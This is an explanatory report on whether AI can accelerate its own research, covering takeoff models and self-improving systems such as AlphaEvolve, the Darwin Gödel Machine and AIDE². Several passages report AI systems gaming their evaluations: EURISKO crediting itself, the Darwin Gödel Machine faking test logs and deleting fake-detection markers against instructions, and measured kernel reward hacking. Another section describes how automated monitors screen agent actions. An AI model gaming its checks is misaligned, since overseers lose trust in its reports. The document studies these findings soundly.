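A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so the equation means that the total cost is the sum of the two costs.

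If two processes each cost $50,000 and AI makes only the second ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100,000 to $55,000. Even if AI makes the second process free, the total is still $50,000. When the two costs start out equal, improving only one process can at most double overall efficiency.

This weakens the feedback loop as well as the savings. A 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 1% multiplied by that process's share of the total cost. The share starts at 50%, so the gain is initially 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, the share is $5,000 out of $55,000, or 9%, so another 1% improvement adds only 0.09%. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so a loop that initially speeds itself up can become too weak to keep doing so.

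A spurt can also end because a process reaches its natural limit. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, AI research can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have room to improve much more.

During a spurt, a laboratory's research would speed up without added staff or computers, just as it would at the start of a lasting acceleration. To tell the two apart, the laboratory would have to know which parts of the training process AI was improving and what share of the total cost the other parts made up. Research could speed up again once AI learned to improve the process that had been slowing it, so progress might come in several spurts.

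### From 20% to 100%

How long people stay important depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was one of the earliest formal attempts to estimate this. Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. The 100% could come from one general system or from many narrow ones working together, and he thought his model fitted the second case better.

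He measured the distance between the two points in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that training the 100% AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% AI, or four factors of ten. He then estimated how fast the largest training run would grow:

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
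|---|---|
| Simple division: 4 factors of ten, at 0.5 a year | 8 |
| More careful model of human investment, without help from AI | 12 |
| Same model, with AI helping to improve software and chips | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

In Davidson's model, partial automation cut the estimate from 12 years to 5, even though the tasks that AI could not yet do slowed the process.

For tasks in AI software and hardware research, the median was 4.3 years. The span is longer because AI may automate such research earlier than other work, and so pass the 20% mark sooner. In the wider economy, a tenth of the runs took 0.8 years or less and another tenth took 12.5 years or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply.

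The weakest part of the model was the factor of 10,000, which Davidson described as only weakly informed by evidence. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. The model also left out training data and environments, and delays in putting AI to use.

Later work has mostly replaced this approach. In 2026, Davidson and others published a more general theory, covering networks of technologies that help to improve one another. Cunningham and colleagues build on it and ask whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, rather than how long it will take to get from one level of AI to another. Their method therefore avoids listing tasks or guessing the distance between the two levels, but it doesn't predict when the last task will be automated. They also doubt that anyone yet knows how people, AI and computing power combine to produce better algorithms.

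### Would the last tasks go one by one?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected the transition to be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is very good at it. Developers also try to make each system as useful as they can, so the mediocre ones should already have large effects.

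The gradual change he expected would still be fast. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the 3% he took as normal.

In the 100-hour project, AI would then take over people's 10 hours of work gradually. Once AI could do half of that work, the project would run about 17 times as fast as at the start. It would run about 34 times as fast once AI could do 8 of the 10 hours, and 100 times as fast once AI could do all of them. The final speed-up is the same as before, but the gradual rise would give people warning of it.

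In a line-by-line response to the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a system can have most of the necessary technology and still have almost none of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world. Christiano had already answered that developers are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a much more general mind.

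Yudkowsky also used weak links to argue against Christiano. He argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour rather than a day changes little, because design is no longer the slow step and regulators and bureaucracies are still slow. Partial automation would then leave economic growth roughly on trend until an AI could bypass the remaining steps altogether. Charles Jones starts from much the same observation but concludes that the large gains will be delayed, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that people will get little warning before they arrive.

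His best-known analogy is a nuclear reactor. If each round of splitting atoms releases 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows without limit. A mediocre self-improving AI might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction leaves out how long each round takes. Neutrons complete a round in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas in Burtsev's model an AI loop just above the threshold could look like ordinary progress for years. Yudkowsky's argument gets stronger as the rounds get shorter, and removing people is one way to shorten them. A gradual transition while people are needed could therefore be followed by a much faster one.

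Developments since 2018 fit Christiano's account of the early stages better. Models became useful to researchers years before they could do most of a project, and laboratories gradually handed work over to them. But his test of world output remains undecided, and automating easy tasks one by one is only weak evidence that the hardest tasks will be automated the same way.

### Working around the person

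The 100-hour example treats the human step as fixed, but a laboratory could redesign the project so that it no longer needs one. Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* argues more generally that companies have built their processes around people as the basic unit, so they have to rethink those processes before they can gain much from automation. Improvements can build up unused in the meantime, and a crisis can then cause a sudden change.

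Suppose that 5 of the 10 human hours in a project go into choosing the most promising of ten approaches, which AI then carries out. If AI works 100 times faster than people, choosing and carrying out one approach takes 5.9 hours, while trying all ten in sequence takes 9, so having the person choose is still faster. If AI works 1,000 times faster, having the person choose takes 5.1 hours, while trying all ten takes 0.9. The human choice is now unnecessary, even though AI hasn't become any better at choosing, and the shortest possible time for the whole project falls from 10 hours to 5.

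This plan uses ten times as much computing power, and it needs an evaluator that can recognise the best result. A program can do that if the goal is faster code, but if the goal is to explain why a model behaves strangely, somebody may have to read all ten reports, which again takes hours of human work.

Some of the time people add would be much easier to remove. According to Anthropic, Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person's input, so ending the wait would make a session up to five times faster. Much of that time is probably spent waiting for somebody to notice a question rather than think about it. A laboratory could cut the delay by having Claude ask its questions in batches, or carry on with its best guess until a person answers.

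New tools can also create work for people. Benjamin Jones discusses comments on his paper by the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points to particle physics. Computers transformed some of the field's main tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools can create new tasks for them. In AI research, an agent that runs a thousand experiments overnight may leave its supervisors with more results to judge than they have ever had.

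## What have systems built to improve themselves achieved?

Since the late 1970s, researchers have built programs that change their own rules, code or tools and keep the changes that work. Some became much better at their tasks. But for gains to feed into further gains (premise 3), a program must also get better at finding improvements. A student who memorises last year's exam answers may score higher this year without being any better at studying.

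### Rules that changed rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His earlier program, AM, had searched for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics with a few hundred rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM rediscovered prime numbers but eventually ran out of worthwhile ideas. Lenat thought its fixed rules no longer suited the concepts it had reached. EURISKO therefore stored its rules in the same form as the things they worked on, so a rule could change other rules or itself.

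EURISKO's most famous success came in a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a navy of spaceships on a fixed budget. EURISKO simulated battles between its designs and used the results to revise both the designs and its rules for designing. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, won in 1981 with a fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they wouldn't slow the rest.

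Lenat helped EURISKO win by regularly going through its results, throwing out poor ideas and steering it towards better ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The game also suited EURISKO, because the rulebook was complete enough for a computer to work out who would win a battle.

EURISKO gave each rule a numerical worth, which rose when the rule helped to discover something valuable. One new rule soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Since the rules could change any safeguard he wrote, he had to put a small part of the program where they couldn't modify it.

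Lenat and the researcher John Seely Brown later explained why the approach had stalled. AM represented mathematical ideas as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one of these often produces another meaningful idea, whereas a small change to a rule of thumb more often produces nonsense. Lenat came to think that programs like AM and EURISKO needed far more knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Most information about EURISKO comes from Lenat's own accounts, so it's hard to tell how much its rules for changing rules contributed to its wins.

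### AlphaEvolve and the 1%

Language models can make changes that are more likely to mean something. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, point out that people used to write the rules for changing a program by hand, whereas a language model can draw on what it already knows about code. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version of it.
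2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models propose specific edits to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with cheap tests, so that bad versions never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new version goes into the database with its score, and the best versions become starting points for later rounds.

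In AlphaEvolve, a small, fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a more capable one occasionally supplies better ones. When the team skipped the database and gave the models the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse, so AlphaEvolve's small improvements do build on one another. It once made 15 successive changes to a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. The resulting program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

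The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The method therefore works on many problems, but each solution is specific to its problem. A better way to pack spheres, for example, does not improve AlphaEvolve.

Its work on Gemini does feed back, because Gemini is the model that proposes the edits. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in one kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This made the kernel 23% faster on average, but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. The two figures together show roughly how much of the training time the kernel had taken up:

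share × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%, so share ≈ 5%

Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%, but that kernel was for running a finished model on a particular type of chip, so the speedup can't be added to the saving in training time.

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving equals a little over three days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 109 such savings a year to supply all of that progress. One saving is tiny by comparison, but a steady supply would add up. Genewein and colleagues note that past efficiency gains have come largely from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

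The time saved for engineers may matter more to the loop than the 1%. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says from weeks to days. Either way, engineers can spend the saved time on other work, and the training figure doesn't include that benefit.

AlphaEvolve also improved the computers it runs on. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered idle computing power equal to 0.7% of the total in Google's data centres. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, although Google's standard design tools later found the same improvement independently. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say it takes months for an improvement to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

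A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure, regularly used to design the next generation of AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. This is good evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful. But DeepMind gives no figure for how much sooner the next chips or Gemini models will arrive, so we don't know how much AlphaEvolve speeds up further AI development.

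AlphaEvolve only works on problems whose solutions can be tested automatically. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical problems within hours, because the definition of a mathematical problem often specifies how to score a solution. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts for whom deciding what to ask for was a large part of the research. They spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

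A newer experiment shows that a large speed-up can be misleading. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (October 2026) reports that a team of AI agents made kernels for a new AI chip 9.3 times faster on average. One kernel became 4.6 times faster and another 21.3 times faster, mainly because the second started much further from the chip's limit. The finished kernels took only 11% to 25% longer than that limit allows, so further work on them could not bring another gain of that size. A few of the agents' entries also used shortcuts that depended on the particular test inputs.

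### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves whatever program it is given, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. The company Sakana AI and a laboratory at the University of British Columbia presented it in 2025. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

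The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent made of ordinary Python code wrapped around a language model. The code determines which tools the model has, how it reads and edits files, and what it does after a failed attempt. Since the agent writes code and is made of code, it can edit itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how each new version takes a set of programming tests and then joins an archive. Any archived version can become the parent of a new one, even if it scored worse than its own parent.

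On SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in software projects, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent improved while using the same language model throughout. It gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and a record of what it had already tried and why it had failed. It also began writing several solutions to a problem and choosing the best.

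These improvements carried over to other models and programming languages, though all of this transfer was within programming. An agent that had developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better when the researchers switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent selected only for its work in Python also improved in Rust, C++ and Go.

The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive. Some weak versions contained an idea that became useful only in their descendants. Kumar's argument for self-improvement faces the objection that a search which accepts only small gains can get stuck. Keeping some worse designs partly answers this by giving the search another way forward, but people had to think of that and build it into the system.

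The agent also found ways around its tests. In some cases it wrote a fake log of running and passing its tests, then treated the log as true. When the researchers scored it on avoiding this behaviour, some versions got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect fakes, although they had been instructed not to. EURISKO's rule for taking credit had exploited much the same weakness more than 40 years earlier.

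The Decoder reported that a two-week run cost about $22,000 and that the final agent still trailed some proprietary systems. This may be partly because the agent's language model could not change. *SIA* (2026) tested how much training the model can add, using a kernel for predicting protein structure. Changing only the harness, the code around the model, made the kernel 1.14 times as fast before progress stopped. When the system could also train the model on the task, the kernel became 14 times as fast. This was a single task, and the training may have made the model better at little else, but the result shows that changes to a harness can stop helping while large improvements are still possible.

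### An agent that rewrites research agents

The company Weco AI applied the same idea to research. In September 2026, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, described a system called AIDE², in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. Each round has five steps:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the code of the best version so far.
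2. The new version receives a set of AI research tasks. Each task comes with an existing program to improve, a score that the agent can see, and a fixed budget in dollars.
3. The new version tries changes until the money runs out, then submits one program for each task.
4. A hidden test scores the submitted programs, and the average becomes the new version's grade.
5. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version becomes the one to rewrite in the next round.

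The tasks involved training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving the prompts and tools of AI agents. An agent that merely exploits the visible score should do poorly on the hidden test, and the fixed budget prevents a version from winning simply by spending more.

Two language models also stayed fixed. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while all the versions it produced used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Weco's staff had developed the outer agent as a product over two years, and it didn't change during the main run. So although the paper calls the process recursive self-improvement, in its main run an agent built by people improved a different agent.

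In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven set new records, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, with Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Five of the seven records came in the first half of the run, and none came in the last 14 proposals. Two other complete runs produced only two and four records.

A record grade can be partly luck. If 99 equally good agents took a noisy test, one of them would still come first, and the system would keep it as an improvement. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four other sets of tasks that had played no part in the selection. In this table, ± gives one standard error, a measure of how far the average might be off by chance:

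| Test | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

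The rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four tasks. The weather result is the most interesting, because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics simulations. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting program on each of three attempts, while the other two agents found it at most once. But this is a single task, so it provides little evidence of how far the improvement would carry over to other sciences.

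The comparison with Weco's product is less impressive than it looks. The difference on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error, and the one on MLE-Bench is small. The clearest win is on ALE-Bench, where Weco's product did no better than the deliberately simple agent the run started from. The gains in the table also level off, since the two records after step 47 brought a clear improvement only on ALE-Bench.

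Most of the changes would look sensible to an engineer. The starting agent always built on its best program so far, so it could spend its whole budget refining one idea. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, favouring those that have worked and those it has tried least. It also no longer puts its entire history into every prompt. This makes the prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the test, and leaves more of the budget for trying ideas.

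At least one of the changes had no effect. The final agent has a rule meant to avoid choosing a program that scored high by luck, but the rule could never change the candidates' ranking. Srikanth and colleagues admit that they can't tell which parts of the final agent produce its gains and which are left over from earlier rounds.

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, better code around one model also helped other models. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash in the final agent scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the starting agent (1,796). But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in both agents. The code around the model may matter less on that benchmark when the model is already strong.

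The researchers also looked for reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. They asked the agents to speed up kernels that were timed in isolation, then used those kernels in training three kinds of model, for 38 combinations in total. They counted a combination as reward hacking if less than half of the speed-up survived in training, or if the kernel crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although the selection process had never measured it. This is encouraging, but the measure can't distinguish a trick from a real improvement that only works in isolation.

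### What people still designed

These systems could change very different things:

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Evaluator | Where the gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its rules of thumb, including rules about rules | A small protected core | A battle simulator in the Traveller game, and Lenat's judgement | Changes to its rules seldom led to useful new ones |
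| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program, and some of its own prompts | The Gemini models during a run, and the search procedure | A test that the user writes | Problems without an automatic test |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The language model and the archive procedure | Public programming tests | 50% on SWE-bench |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Both language models, the outer agent and the rule for accepting changes | Hidden tests that Weco chose | No new record in the last 14 proposals |

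Each system had a great deal of freedom within a process that people had designed. People chose the tasks, decided what counted as better, set the budget and built the outer procedure that chooses which versions to keep. In *DarwinX*, from August 2026, Salesforce used an archive much like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine and again kept the language model fixed. The paper's main contribution was a better selection rule, which the researchers devised themselves.

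Chen, Wang and Qu reviewed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). They found that nearly all involve bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, usually with an automatic score and people checking the results. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process used to improve it. They also found that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is most reliable, as with formal proofs, and worst where a model judges itself.

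By this standard, the recent systems are mostly bounded, even the one that rewrites its own code. They support premise 1, that AI can improve individual research tasks. They also show that improving an AI agent can be such a task, as premise 2 says. But they can't show that a process can improve *any* task, because people picked tasks that already had a score.

Some researchers now want to let the evaluator improve too. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system in which agents and their evaluators develop together, so that the tests get harder as the agents get better. The team calls the work preliminary and says longer runs are needed to find out how far the method can go. If the method works, people would no longer have to supply the evaluator, but they would also lose the fixed standard that lets them tell whether the agents are really improving.

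Some self-improving agents can already affect their own evaluation through their code. During Weco's run, one task had a faulty scoring program that crashed on every case if a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents the crash. The Darwin Gödel Machine could also affect its evaluation, but it deleted the markers used to catch it instead of repairing a fault.

### Better at the task, or better at improving?

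Researchers can test whether a system has become better at improving by giving the old and new versions the same starting point and letting each run the improvement process. If the new version gets further, or makes the same progress sooner, it's a better improver. A rising score isn't enough to show this, since an improver that never changes can also produce a long series of gains.

The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a version of this test. In a control experiment where the original agent made all the changes, the results were far worse than when its improved descendants made them. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that a system can become better at improving itself. The result makes sense because rewriting an agent is programming, and the agent was getting better at programming.

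Even so, the control doesn't show that the returns were growing. An agent whose gains shrink every round, like those of Yudkowsky's compiler, would still beat one that never changes. The original agent also scored only 20% on SWE-bench, so a better improver was probably easy to find.

Weco ran a harder comparison, which it calls the ignition test. It started with the agent from step 47 and had either that same agent or Weco's product do the rewriting, with three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 when the discovered agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when Weco's product did. The runs with the discovered agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's product, but with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

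The agent from step 47, created in a run of a few days, did about as well in this role as Weco's product, which people had developed for two years. That would be impressive if it held up, though Weco's product had also directed the run that created the agent. The comparison left out the starting agent, so it can't show whether the rewrites made the step 47 agent a better improver than the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control tested this.

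A small effect would be easy to miss. Suppose a fixed improver adds 10 points in every round, while a self-improving one adds 10, then 11, then 12.1. After three rounds the totals are 30 and 33.1, and run-to-run variation of several points could easily hide that difference. More rounds would widen the gap but also cost more, because each one requires running a new research agent on the whole set of tasks. Weco says it can't afford a decisive test. The leading AI companies have far more computing power, but as Chen and colleagues note, outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

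## How much of AI research do people still do?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. AI now does most of the coding and running of experiments, while people still make most of the decisions that require research judgement. AI is also taking over more of the checking, although that is harder to measure. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and several measure something narrower than they seem to.

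### Code and experiments

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but the company says they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate automatically.

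People's falling share of the code doesn't prove that they are doing less, because the total has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day would now merge 800, and if Claude wrote 80% of them, 160 would come from somewhere else. On these figures alone, people could be writing more code than before, even though their share had fallen from nearly all of it to a fifth. They probably aren't, since some of the 160 lines are generated automatically and one employee reports having written no code for about five months.

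Anthropic's training-code test is a cleaner measure of execution because every model gets the same task. The average speed-up on it rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. The human speed-up of 4 times reflects only four to eight hours of work, so it doesn't show how far a skilled person would get in a month.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts the time agents spend working. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures how much the company uses agents but not how much they achieve, since an agent can run all day on a job that a person would finish in twenty minutes. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too.

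OpenAI then looked at how often agents succeed at tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a short answer to a question to a complete change of plan, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This looks better than OpenAI's equivalent figure, but the two figures don't establish whose agents depend more on people. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no correction, whereas OpenAI includes successes that needed help. The tasks also differ, and in both cases an AI system judged the outcome.

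On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose and define the tasks, so the claim is mostly about carrying them out. A system that often needs help with tasks that would take a researcher half a day could still meet this definition.

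### What it means for Claude to lead

Later in September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the top three levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without any person.

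Suppose a training run keeps crashing. At level 3, an engineer might tell Claude which records to read and which settings to test. At level 4, she would ask it to fix the crashes and then approve its solution. At level 5, Claude would notice the problem, decide it was worth fixing, test a repair and install it without asking anyone.

Anthropic found that Claude led less than 1% of its AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Globaia, whose website charts the progress of AI, lists the results for the months between as 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July. The index covers 378 kinds of task. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5, so people still supervised the work that Claude led.

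Claude also did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. When the company compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff, they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale is hard for people to apply too.

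A rater that is always within one level can still overstate how often Claude leads, because "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart. For example, if Claude leads 10 out of 100 tasks and collaborates on 80, and the rater confuses the two levels one time in five, it would correctly rate 8 tasks as "leads" and wrongly add 16 more. The reported total would be 24, more than twice the true number.

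But a constant error couldn't make a flat trend look like a rise from 1% to 26%. So the rise is better evidence than the exact level, provided the rater didn't become more generous over those months.

### Who makes the research decisions

In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, but that result depends heavily on how the company chose the cases. The 129 cases came from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as why a model had scored poorly on a test. Anthropic included only moments when the researcher had taken a detour, which favors the model because it leaves out the researchers' better decisions.

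The other 127 cases, where the person's move was already strong and the models won only about 20% of the time, help to correct for this. Suppose a fifth of a researcher's decisions are detours and a model wins at these two rates. Its overall win rate would be:

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

The model would win half of all decisions only if the researcher took a detour about two thirds of the time. This calculation is rough because nobody knows how common detours are, and the two sets leave out decisions that were neither poor nor strong. The judge, another copy of Claude, also knew how the session had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

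The improvement since November 2025, when the best model won 51% of the time, is more convincing because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. Claude's judgement about the next step seems to be improving, even if a good researcher's is usually still better.

AI looks more capable in a longer project. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a team of AI agents working on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power.

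The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which takes some research judgement. But they had far more working hours than the two researchers, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases.

People still mostly decide what to research. In Epoch AI's ratings, as Globaia summarises them, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, dividing up computing power and deciding what to release are all rated level 1, where AI helps people think and people decide. Epoch calls its ratings best guesses.

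OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of it in August 2026. The volume of output is a poor measure of planning's importance, because a decision that redirects a month of work may take one sentence. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

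### Who checks the results

Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be watching it less closely, and the correction rate alone doesn't show which. Anthropic's engineers disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

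AI agents now produce more than people could read. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

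These monitors look for harmful behaviour, so an honest mistake in the analysis of an experiment could get past both. The figures therefore show that AI does nearly all routine safety screening at Anthropic, but not how often a person checks that a research result is right.

### How much faster the research goes

Several people have tried to estimate how much AI adds to what researchers could do alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the staff's own estimates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal opinion, bases his estimate on how much code the staff produce. METR itself studied Anthropic's overall progress in a report of 5 November 2026, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes in detail.

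| Who made the estimate | Date | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Anthropic employees, in a poll | March 2026 | A person's output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median) |
| Redwood Research | April 2026 | How much AI speeds up the staff's work | 1.55 times |
| Kwa | July 2026 | A researcher's total output with coding agents | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic employees, in informal polls | October 2026 | A person's output with the best internal model, compared with no AI | About 12 times |
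| METR | November 2026 | Anthropic's rate of progress, compared with its rate before October 2025 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

The polls deserve the least weight. Anthropic expects the true figure for March was somewhat below 4. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. It also considered the October polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's 1.55 is also a low-confidence guess, but it was closer to what its author thought well-informed Anthropic employees believed.

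Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output can't have risen as much. He used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them gave a gain from coding agents of more than twofold. But he assumes that the code is as good and as concise as the code people used to write. If Claude takes three lines to do what a person did in one, the real gain is smaller.

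METR had much better evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speedup didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

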